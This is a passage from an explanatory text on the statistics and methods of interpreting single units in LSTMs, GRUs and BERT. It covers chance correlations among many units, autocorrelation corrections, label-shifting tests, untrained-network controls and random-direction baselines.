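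A printed passage of 1,000 characters is only a third of one per cent of the test text, so it can miss some of what a unit responds to. If a quotation cell also turns on in some construction that appears once every 5,000 characters on average, the passage has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no example of it, while the whole test text would contain about 60. Running the unit over the full text and counting its errors takes very little effort and would be more informative than another picture.

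### A unit for the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, estimated how many units could be interpreted this way. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on the first seven million characters of the English Wikipedia, ran the training text through it again, and recorded the five inputs on which each unit was most active. About 40 units, or 16 per cent, showed patterns that looked meaningful, three times the share estimated in the blog post. Both studies judged the patterns by eye and shared no criterion, so the difference doesn't show that one network was more interpretable than the other.

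The most interesting unit tends to peak at the ends of words. It also peaks inside longer words, at the end of "it" in "its" and of "according" in "accordingly". The unit might mark the end of a familiar string of letters, or it might predict that a space comes next.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested the second reading by correlating the unit's activation with the probability that the network gave to a space. The correlation over the whole training text was only 0.08, so a linear relation explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in either. The unit also did not peak at a closing bracket, where a space is likely. Both results count against the space reading, but they don't show how well the unit follows the ends of words. Testing that would require counting how often it peaks at the ends of words and how often it peaks elsewhere.

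In a further experiment, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a second LSTM on the first network's hidden state to find boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, such as the one in "drink+ing". They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found, and has a maximum of 100.

| Type of boundary | F1 |
|---|---|
| Actual end of a word | 90.9 |
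| Inside a word, where a word could end ("drink+ing") | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end ("dis+like") | 27.6 |

The network seems to recognize parts of words mainly because they look like whole words. One error is consistent with this, since the second LSTM split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". These results also match what the word unit seems to do, but the second LSTM could read all 256 units, so it might have scored just as high without the word unit. Nobody tested this by ablating the unit.

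Kementchedjhieva and Lopez warn against expecting a word unit in every such network. They cite work in which a different random start for the same network led to very different processing, and they call themselves "lucky" to have found theirs.

### Neurons for who has the flag

The same search works when the sequence isn't text. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agent receives only the pixels on its screen and its points, and its memory includes two LSTMs, one that updates at every step and one that updates less often.

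Jaderberg and colleagues report a neuron that is active if and only if the agent's teammate is holding the flag. The game software provides the true situation at every step, so no person has to judge it. For each property, they recorded 100 games of 4,500 steps and used an algorithm to find the single neuron and threshold that best separated the steps where the property held from those where it didn't. If the threshold classified more than 97 per cent of the 450,000 steps correctly, they called the neuron distinctly selective.

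This is a great improvement on coloured text, but "if and only if" is stronger than the rule, since an error rate of just under 3 per cent allows almost nine seconds of wrong answers in a five-minute game. More seriously, accuracy means little without knowing how common the property is. If a teammate held the flag on only 2 per cent of steps, always answering "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time and would pass without using any neuron's activity.

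Jaderberg and colleagues also tracked how the agent represented whether its teammate had the flag as training progressed. After about 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, and at around 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. A single-neuron code may therefore develop late, out of a distributed one, and a researcher who inspects a network early in training might miss it. The finished agent had four highly selective neurons, while a simpler agent trained by playing against itself had two. This difference may not mean much, because the counts are tiny and the simpler agent had one LSTM to search instead of two.

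For a neuron that is active when an opponent holds the flag, the researchers also calculated which pixels most affected its value. In one example, these pixels at first showed the opponent with the flag. Four steps later, when the flag was back at its base, they showed the status information on the screen. This helps explain what drives the neuron, but not whether the agent's play depends on it. The study reports no experiment that removed a neuron.

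### Starting from a phrase or a group of units

Inspecting units one by one is slow and favours units with striking patterns. Two interactive tools let the user start from something other than an individual unit.

In LSTMVis, the user starts with a hypothesis about a stretch of text. Suppose it is that some units follow noun phrases. The user selects a phrase such as "a little prince" and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool then finds every unit that stays at or above the threshold from the first word of the selection, at step $a$, to the last, at step $b$:

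$$S = \{\,k : h_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or just after the phrase, which removes units that are always on. The tool then searches the whole dataset for other stretches of text where many of the same units are on and lists the 50 best matches. The hypothesis looks better if nearly all of the matches are noun phrases, but the user should drop it if they have nothing in common.

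Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. Selecting a noun phrase brought up almost only noun phrases, and selecting the beginning of a verb phrase brought up mainly verb phrases. These patterns belong to sets of units, and the researchers found that single units with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from those for quotations, brackets and commas. Single units could be quite meaningful in a network trained on 219,000 chords from pop and rock songs, where some turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved.

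Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool gives clues for further analysis but can't confirm a hypothesis. It also misses units that mark quotations with negative activations. As the previous section explained, training may give a quotation unit either sign, and a unit with an activation of −0.9 inside quotations won't reach a positive threshold there.

RNNVis begins with groups of units. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that earlier displays picked out a few units that were easy to interpret, although most of the information is spread over many. Their tool first calculates each unit's average response to each word. For an LSTM this is the average change in the cell state when the word comes in, over all $N_w$ occurrences of the word $w$:

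$$s_k(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \left(c_{t,k} - c_{t-1,k}\right)$$

The tool then clusters units and words together, so that each group of units appears beside the words that change its activity most. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, one cluster of words contained prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another contained "would", "could" and "should".

The display also helped to find a fault in a GRU trained to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews. Strong words such as "worst" were missing from the negative cluster. Ming and colleagues then found three positive reviews for every negative one in the training data. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, its accuracy on test reviews rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent.

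An average response suits units that react to particular words but can miss a unit that stores a state. In the hand-built quotation cell, a straight quotation mark raises the value by about 2 when it opens a quotation and lowers it by about 2 when it closes one. The average change is close to zero, so the cell hardly seems to respond to the one character that controls it. RNNVis can also show the full spread of a unit's responses to a word, which would reveal the two groups of values, but a user would need to suspect this unit already to open that view.

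## Picking the best match among thousands of units

Instead of reading coloured passages, a researcher can rank the units automatically. They label every character, say 1 inside quotations and 0 outside, correlate these labels with each unit's activations, and keep the unit with the strongest correlation. Some unit will always rank first, even if none of them is related to quotations, and in a large network this chance correlation can look very convincing.

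### The best of N unrelated units

Suppose the researcher has $n$ independent observations of a unit and a property that are in fact unrelated. Their correlation $r$ will rarely be exactly zero. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, give the standard description of how far it strays. Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

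turns $r$ into a number that approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. So $Z = z\sqrt{n-3}$ follows the standard normal distribution, and for a single unit its size averages about 0.8.

Now let there be $N$ unrelated units that are also independent of one another. The largest $|Z|$ stays below $t$ only if all $N$ of them do, which has probability $(2\Phi(t)-1)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kramer, Eden and colleagues (2009), in *Network inference — with confidence — from multivariate time series*, needed a usable form of this because they scored pairs of brain recordings by their strongest correlation over 201 time lags. Their approximation is

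$$\Pr(\max|Z| \le t) \approx \exp\!\left(-2e^{-a(t-b)}\right), \quad a=\sqrt{2\ln N}, \quad b = a - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2a}$$

The mean of this distribution is $b + (\ln 2 + 0.577)/a$. For $N = 4{,}096$, a realistic size for a large LSTM layer, $a$ is 4.08, $b$ is 3.51 and the mean is 3.82. Undoing Fisher's transformation gives an expected best correlation of about $\tanh(3.82/\sqrt{n-3})$. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from a study.

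| Independent observations | One unrelated unit, typical size | Best of 512 | Best of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With 30 observations, the best of 4,096 unrelated units accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the property by chance. The number of observations affects the best correlation much more than the number of units does. With 100 observations, testing eight times as many units raises the best correlation only from 0.32 to 0.37. Increasing the observations to 1,000 then lowers it from 0.37 to 0.12.

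The units of a real network are correlated with one another, so searching them amounts to fewer independent tries at a chance match. If all 4,096 were copies of one unit, the best match would be no better than a single unit's, but the reduction is usually modest. If the 4,096 units behaved like 64 independent ones, the best chance correlation at $n=100$ would still be about 0.26. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 variables unrelated to a target, first all independent and then with half of them correlated at 0.8, and found that these correlations did not affect the best accidental match very strongly.

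### Why a long text may hold few observations

The table is relevant even to a researcher with 100,000 characters, because neighbouring characters are not independent observations. If they were, the best accidental correlation at that $n$ would be close to 0.01. But if the text is inside a quotation at one character, it is almost certainly still inside it at the next, and a cell with a forget gate near 1 also barely changes between them. A passage with 25 quotations therefore gives the researcher something closer to 25 chances to catch a mismatch than to thousands.

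The effective sample size $\nu$ is the number of independent observations that would leave the same uncertainty about the correlation. Let $\rho_k$ be the unit's correlation with its own value $k$ characters later, and $\gamma_k$ the same for the property. The standard estimate, which Medrano and colleagues trace to work by Bartlett in 1935, is

$$\nu = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{n}\,\rho_k\gamma_k}$$

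If both correlations shrink by a constant factor per character, $\rho$ for the unit and $\gamma$ for the property, the effective sample size is about $n(1-\rho\gamma)/(1+\rho\gamma)$. Only the product matters, so a unit whose values are uncorrelated from one character to the next causes no problem, however slowly the property changes. The effective sample size falls sharply when both change slowly. A label that switches at random once every 200 characters on average has $\gamma = 0.99$. With an equally slow unit, 100,000 characters are equivalent to about 1,000 independent observations. If both factors are 0.999, so that the label switches once every 2,000 characters on average, the same text is equivalent to about 100 observations, and the best of 4,096 unrelated units should reach a correlation of 0.37 with the label.

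Accidental matches are a much bigger problem in short passages. With both factors at 0.99, a printed passage of 1,000 characters is equivalent to about ten independent observations, and the best accidental match among 4,096 units then has a correlation of roughly 0.9. That unit might closely follow the only quotation in the passage. Over 100,000 characters, chance can't plausibly produce a correlation of 0.9, so this objection wouldn't apply to a cell like Karpathy's that kept matching quotations through a whole novel.

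These corrections are approximate. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, point out that Fisher's transformation no longer gives the correlation a stable spread when successive values depend on each other. Medrano and colleagues found that estimates of $\nu$ become biased for very slow signals, where researchers need them most. A rough correction is still better than none, but *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) reviews 30 studies of conversations with language models and finds that 26 neither reported the correlation between successive turns nor corrected for it.

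### Neurons from the wrong experiment

Neuroscientists have already run into this problem. Many studies reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Depending on the significance threshold, 12 to 40 per cent of the neurons qualified. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) asked how many neurons would qualify even if they were unrelated to action values.

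Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that chose between two actions in sessions of about 174 trials. Each session had four blocks, and reward probabilities changed only between blocks, so the learner's two action values drifted slowly. They then paired neurons recorded in other experiments, trial by trial, with these simulated values. They counted a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity was significantly related to exactly one of the two values. If trials were independent, slightly under 10 per cent of unrelated neurons should pass this test.

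| Neurons | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| 89 neurons from the motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia neurons, matched to unrelated simulated values | 43% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted at random | 42% |
| Simulated neurons that really did encode an action value | 42% |

The test gave the same result for neurons that encoded the value as for neurons whose activity drifted at random. Doubling the number of blocks left the share of false matches about the same. The standard test treats every trial as independent evidence, so with more trials it accepts weaker relationships, while slow drift still produces strong ones.

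As a remedy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. The activity of a real action-value neuron should fit the values from its own session better. In recordings from an earlier basal ganglia study, the standard regression classified 32 per cent of 214 neurons as action-value neurons, and this comparison classified 3.6 per cent. However, the comparison recognised only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that really encoded a value.

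In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied with a larger set of recordings and four stricter tests, including this comparison between sessions. The number of action-value neurons fell but stayed above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They also noticed that all their sessions had a similar block structure, so values from another session resembled the real ones, and the comparison may have rejected genuine action-value neurons. Slow drift clearly inflated the original counts, but it probably doesn't explain all of the neurons counted.

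In 2021, Guido Meijer found that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. An LSTM unit with a long memory could also correlate with an unrelated signal by chance.

### Trying many properties

Ranking 4,096 units against 50 candidate properties means examining 204,800 pairs. At $n=100$, this raises the expected best accidental correlation from 0.37 to about 0.44. The researcher may also try both the cell state and the hidden state, several layers, several thresholds, or a delay of a few characters, and each choice adds more comparisons. Kramer and colleagues warn that a significance test that ignores such a choice gives p-values that are too small. The number of comparisons is hardest to establish when someone sees a unit's activity first and then thinks of a property that fits, because nobody records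 the properties they considered and dropped.

Picking the unit with the highest measured correlation also overstates how closely it tracks a property, even when the match is real. Suppose 100 units each have a true correlation of 0.3 with the property, and a researcher measures all of them on 100 independent observations. Because of sampling error, the highest measured correlation will average about 0.51, which is about 70% too high.

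The inflation grows when the search can combine variables. Fan and colleagues describe gene-expression data from 90 people, where a standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.92. They argue that this means little until it is compared with the best fit that 25 variables chosen from 47,292 unrelated ones would have achieved. By the formula above, even the best single unrelated measurement would reach a correlation of about 0.44.

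### Fresh text and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to pick the unit on one text and measure it on another. At $n=100$, an unrelated unit that was picked for scoring 0.37 on the first text will typically score about 0.08 on the second, while the genuine unit from the example above falls back to 0.3. The second text should come from another chapter or book. If the researcher instead assigns alternate characters to the two sets, a unit whose activation changes slowly has nearly the same values in both, so a chance match in one set also appears in the other.

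When there isn't enough text to split, the researcher can require a stronger correlation. At the usual 5 per cent level, a single unit needs a correlation of about 0.20 with 100 observations, and around 205 of 4,096 unrelated units will reach that by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation to 0.42 for 4,096 units and 0.48 for all 204,800 pairs. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) suggests a lower threshold for the best of $m$ analyses, the level that one analysis of pure noise would exceed with probability $1/m$. This is a useful reference point for the best unit's correlation, but it is too lenient as a test, because at least one of $m$ independent noise analyses will exceed it about 63 per cent of the time.

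*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, from January 2026, applies a Bonferroni correction to a search for interpretable units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN is not recurrent, so the results are not direct evidence about LSTMs, but the method would also apply to them. Knauer and Rodner fed the model data on emergency patients, recorded 192 units in each of 12 layers, and used diagnostic codes as the candidate concepts.

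For each concept, Knauer and Rodner rank all $N$ units by mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about whether the concept applies. A unit's surprisal for a concept is $-\ln(\text{share of units that rank at least as high})$. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all $C$ concepts. If units and concepts are unrelated, and a unit's surprisals are independent across concepts, a selectivity of at least $s$ has probability $(1-s)^{C-1}$. Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of the p-values for rank and selectivity by $2NC$ to correct for testing both measures on every unit-concept pair.

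The rank can never pass this test. The top unit for a concept has a p-value of $1/N$, and multiplying by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is more than 1. This is appropriate because some unit always ranks first. Selectivity can pass, but the threshold is high. With 20 concepts, a selectivity of 0.5 has a probability of about one in 500,000 for a given pair, but its p-value is 0.18 after correction for 2,304 units.

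Knauer and Rodner ran the search for four prediction tasks and tested the pair that best combined surprisal and selectivity in each. Two of the four pairs were significant, and the other two had p-values of 0.89 and 1.00. The best result, a unit for congenital malformations in a model predicting transfer to intensive care, had a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of about 0.000002. The search found some units that chance doesn't easily explain, but none that responded almost exclusively to one concept. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their calculation ignores dependence between units in the same network and between related diagnoses. It would also need a correction for slow signals if applied to an LSTM processing a novel.

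### Sliding the labels along the text

A test for slow signals must break the connection between the unit and the property while leaving both as slow as before. Randomly shuffling the labels makes them change too quickly. It turns long quotations into scattered characters, so almost any slow unit will fit the real labels better than the shuffled ones.

Sliding the whole sequence of labels along the text keeps the quotations intact. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, work out how to do this properly:

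1. Remove $m$ characters from each end of the unit's activations.
2. Correlate what remains with the labels at every shift from $m$ characters earlier to $m$ characters later, including no shift.
3. Count the shifts, again including no shift, at which the correlation is at least as strong as with no shift. Call this $B$.
4. Reject the idea that the unit and the property are unrelated if $B/(m+1)$ is at most 0.05.

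Dividing by $m+1$ is stricter than dividing by the number of shifts, $2m+1$. The test uses the stricter divisor because neighbouring shifts give nearly the same correlation and don't count as separate comparisons. Yuan and Shou prove that this version makes false discoveries no more often than it should, provided the labels are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour does not change along the text. A novel that begins with pages of description and ends in constant dialogue would violate this condition.

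The smallest possible p-value, $1/(m+1)$, is often too large for a search over many units. Testing 4,096 units separately with a Bonferroni correction requires $m$ to be at least 81,919, and therefore more than 160,000 characters of text. It is better to repeat the whole search at every shift and compare the best matches. Yuan and Shou's test allows any measure of correlation, including the strongest correlation across all units, so this approach accounts for how slowly the signals change, the number of units and the correlations between units all at once.

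Sliding works badly for properties that repeat at regular intervals. If every line has 70 characters, labels for the position in the line are identical after a shift of 70, so even a perfect line-length cell will fit the shifted labels as well as the original ones. Shin and colleagues found the same weakness in comparisons between similar sessions.

### Untrained networks

A unit that passes all these tests is related to the property, but the relation may not come from training. The state of an LSTM with random weights still depends on the text. If a quotation mark raises a unit's activation, the activation will be slightly higher at the start of quotations than elsewhere, and with enough text that difference becomes statistically significant.

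*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that several interpretation methods, including probes, also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and calls for tests against explicit alternatives.

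The obvious control is to run the same search on several untrained networks of the same architecture. If their best units match quotations as well as the trained network's best unit does, the match is no evidence that training produced a quotation unit. Untrained recurrent networks can perform surprisingly well. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) cites earlier work in which LSTMs with random weights beat many trained models on several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains.

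Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared trained and untrained networks on parts of speech. They used ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions. A linear probe on the second layer identified the part of speech of 96.6 per cent of words. When they replaced ELMo's LSTMs with an untrained one, the probe still reached 96.3 per cent. The untrained LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison shows how little the trained LSTMs added to this score, rather than what a wholly random network can do.

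An untrained LSTM is a poor control for accidental matches with slowly changing properties. With small random weights and zero gate biases, its forget gates sit near 0.5, so its cells keep less than a thousandth of a stored value after ten characters. Training can produce cells that change much more slowly, and these match slowly changing properties by accident more often. The sliding test accounts for these matches because it uses the trained network's own cells, so the researcher needs it as well as the untrained control.

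### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang worried about a different explanation, that a probe might learn the task itself. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be a 7 and "ran" always a 31. Because these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

They subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and call the difference the probe's selectivity, which is not the same thing as the selectivity of a unit. On ELMo's first layer, the results for parts of speech were:

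| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe was hardly better at the real task but far better at memorising, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The control also distinguished the trained and untrained LSTMs, which had looked equivalent. Accuracy on the real task exceeded accuracy on the control by 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and by 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on recognising individual words with the untrained network than with ELMo.

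Two later papers dispute the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language because it gives each word only one label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. In natural language, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and subtracting it can penalise a network for making words easy to recognise.

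A single unit with one threshold can't memorise random labels for thousands of words, so memorisation is less of a worry in unit searches. The control is still useful in a modified form, where the researcher gives words random labels and searches all the units for the best match. A unit that reacts strongly to "the" may fit these labels quite well because "the" is so common. If the best unit for nouns does no better than the best units for random sets of equally common words, it may be following a few frequent words. The control helps much less for quotations, because the same word can occur inside and outside them and random word labels don't persist from one word to the next.

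## Naming a unit from its strongest inputs

A researcher who has no property to rank units by can pick a single unit, list the inputs that activate it most strongly, and name whatever they have in common. However, in at least one well-studied network, this works just as well for random directions in activation space as for single units.

### Strongest contexts in a GRU

*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) applied this method to a network trained on captions and the pictures they describe. The network contains two GRUs that each read the caption word by word. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts a numerical summary of the picture. The researchers ran captions from outside the training set through the network and recorded every unit's activation at every word. For each unit, they then read the few words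 leading up to each of its 20 highest activations.

| GRU | Some of one unit's strongest contexts | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | "engine car traveling", "watches cars racing", "with passengers driving" | a vehicle, then a verb of travel |
| Next word | "on the shore", "at the end", "on the side" | a preposition, "the" and a noun |
| Picture | "cables on it", "camera parts and", "cords and cables" | electronics |
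| Picture | "two teddy bears", "three teddy bears", "teddy bears sitting" | teddy bears |

The names fit, though not perfectly. "With passengers driving" doesn't contain a vehicle, although the caption may mention one just before.

Kádár and colleagues also looked for units that carry information beyond the last few words. They trained a regression to predict each word's grammatical function from the activations and every sequence of up to four recent words, then inspected the units with the largest weights. A unit that only tracked recent words should add little to this regression, but some of the units they inspected still seemed to respond only to particular words.

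One unit in the picture GRU appears to respond to food. In one caption, its activation rises a little at "broccoli", falls, rises again at "plate" and peaks at "potatoes". The 20 contexts that activate it most strongly all contain several foods, so it may respond to a food that comes after another food. But the researchers plotted only captions on which a unit's activation was in its highest tenth, so the plots can't show whether this unit stays low in some captions with two foods.

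The whole method rests on an assumption that Kádár and colleagues state openly, that high activation indicates importance.

### A misleading list from a working cell

A list of a unit's strongest inputs can mislead even when the unit works as intended. For example, the hand-built quotation cell described earlier jumps up in value at an opening quotation mark and then loses one per cent with each character. Suppose a 1,000-character passage alternates between 30 characters of quotation, starting with the opening mark, and 70 characters outside quotation, ten times over. The ten highest activations fall on the ten opening marks. A researcher who read this list would call the unit an opening-mark detector, though it is positive throughout every quotation.

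If the cell had the opposite sign, its strongest inputs would be the ten closing marks, and the researcher would give the same mechanism a different name.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested names of this kind on several collections of text. BERT is a transformer, so it processes all the words of a sentence together and carries no state from one word to the next. For each sentence, the researchers took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer assigns to a marker at the start. These numbers often serve as a summary of the sentence, and each one counts as a neuron.

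The 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are about what a song means. Among the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and describe an event, such as a football club entering talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they describe people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

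A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have given neuron 221 a clear name, which the other two lists would have contradicted. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that this neuron was not unusual. The neurons they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

A simplified example with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose a collection covers four topics, and BERT places the sentences about each one close together, near the corners of a square at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On a direction 30 degrees from the first axis, the corner at (1, 1) scores 1.37 and the next highest scores only 0.37, so the ten strongest sentences all share a topic. The direction points at the corner where those sentences happen to lie, but it doesn't measure their topic. In a collection with other topics in other places, the strongest sentences would be about something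 else.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. A linear classifier could easily separate the four collections using BERT's activations, so they occupy different regions. The distances between the strongest sentences were also closer to those expected of near neighbours when annotators had found a pattern in the sentences than when they hadn't. But the overlap with the expected distances was small in both cases, so I would not take this measurement as proof that neighbourhoods explain most of the patterns.

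A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest inputs for 56 of the 768 neurons. But outliers don't explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 per cent of the questions.

Some of BERT's neurons did relate to words consistently. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation, then counted 915 common words in each group. For about 1.6 per cent of neuron-word pairs, or about 11,000, the word's frequency rose steadily with activation in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. Chance would produce practically no such pairs. The words included "can", "is" and "was", which hardly anyone would notice in a list of ten sentences.

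A unit's name may hold only for the dataset it was based on. A quotation cell found in *War and Peace* may actually follow direct speech, because most quotation marks in a novel enclose speech. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, recommends testing an interpretation on data where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. The quotation cell could be tested on a text that puts quotation marks around titles and single words, where it should still turn on if it follows quotation marks.

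### Lists for random directions

In the same study, Bolukbasi and colleagues also drew random directions, which combine all 768 neurons with random weights, and listed the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For comparison, they drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged every set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

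| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| 33 random directions | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| 29 random sets | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets of sentences in which annotators found a pattern.

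A readable list therefore doesn't show that a unit is special, even if the unit's name stays the same across datasets. If neuron 221 had favoured questions about songs in every collection, a random direction might still have had an equally stable name, and there would be no reason to think that neuron 221's axis has a particular role in BERT.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation puts the true share between about 61 and 91 per cent for neurons and between 66 and 91 per cent for random directions. The readable share could be nearly 20 percentage points higher for neurons than for random directions, or about 20 points lower. Both ranges are still far above the one for random sets, which has an upper limit of 31 per cent.

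The table also shows why one annotator isn't enough. Working alone, the two annotators found a pattern in a third of the random sets on average. Annotators also differed widely, with one finding 23 patterns in 40 directions and another finding 40 in 25.

### From BERT to gated units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that random directions look as meaningful as single units in networks that classify images. They collected the images that most activated single units and those that most activated random combinations of units. Judging by eye, they found that the images within each set seemed to share recognisable features, but they did not count how often this happened.

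In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) responded by measuring how closely units matched labelled concepts. They compared each of 256 units from AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places, with up to 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each unit, they marked the parts of every image where its activation was in its highest 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area where these parts overlapped the labelled concept by the area covered by either. They counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the result was above 0.04, which is a generous threshold.

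Then they rotated the 256 axes at random, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, but the layer remained just as useful for the task. When they retrained the later layers of a similar network, it reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with rotated axes and 51.9 per cent with the original ones.

This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the strongest images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. So units can be much better detectors than random directions even when their lists of strongest images look equally good.

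Whether units are special also depends on the network. AlexNet sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. Apart from a rescaling, the final BERT values that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined don't go through a unit-by-unit operation like this, so there is much less reason to expect concepts to align with BERT's units. A GRU is closer to AlexNet because, like an LSTM, it gates each unit separately. Its units should therefore differ more from random directions than BERT's do, although the gates don't guarantee it.

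This doesn't make the lists from Kádár and colleagues good evidence that single units are interpretable, because random directions in a GRU may also have lists that are easy to interpret. Captions that end in similar words tend to leave the network in similar states, so the strongest contexts for almost any direction may look alike. The study includes no random directions, so there is no way to tell whether a pattern like "a vehicle, then a verb of travel" is clearer than the pattern for a typical direction.

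It would be easy to add this control:

1. Divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation.
2. Draw random weights $w_k$ and compute $\sum_k w_k h_{t,k}$ at every word.
3. List the strongest contexts for these sums, and mix the lists with those of real units.
4. Ask at least two people, who don't know which lists are which, to name what each list shares.

The rescaling matters because a few units may vary much more than the others. If one of 512 independent units varies ten times as much as each of the others, a random combination of the raw values will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with that unit, so it isn't a clean comparison.

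### What a list encourages people to assume

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that displays of single neurons encourage three assumptions that researchers often fail to check.

The display may not represent the neuron's behaviour, though people assume it does. The opening-mark list, for example, leaves out how the neuron responds to the other 29 characters of each quotation.

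People also assume that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task. A list of the neuron's strongest inputs can't support this, because it shows only what activates the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image classifiers with a penalty on units that respond selectively to particular classes. They found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it could improve performance, so a network may contain selective units without needing their selectivity.

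The remaining assumption is that the neuron is typical of the network. In their main table, Kádár and colleagues print the contexts of five example units for each GRU. Readers can't tell from these examples how many other units would look as clear.

Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intended or not, and that researchers can project their own interpretations onto what they see. The annotators of BERT's sentences found patterns at very different rates, which supports this warning.

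Still, I think these objections apply only to stopping at the list. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, provided it leads to a falsifiable hypothesis. Lists are very good for this step. Few people would think of the label "a food that comes after another food" before seeing the food unit, so a search that ranks units against prepared labels would probably miss it.

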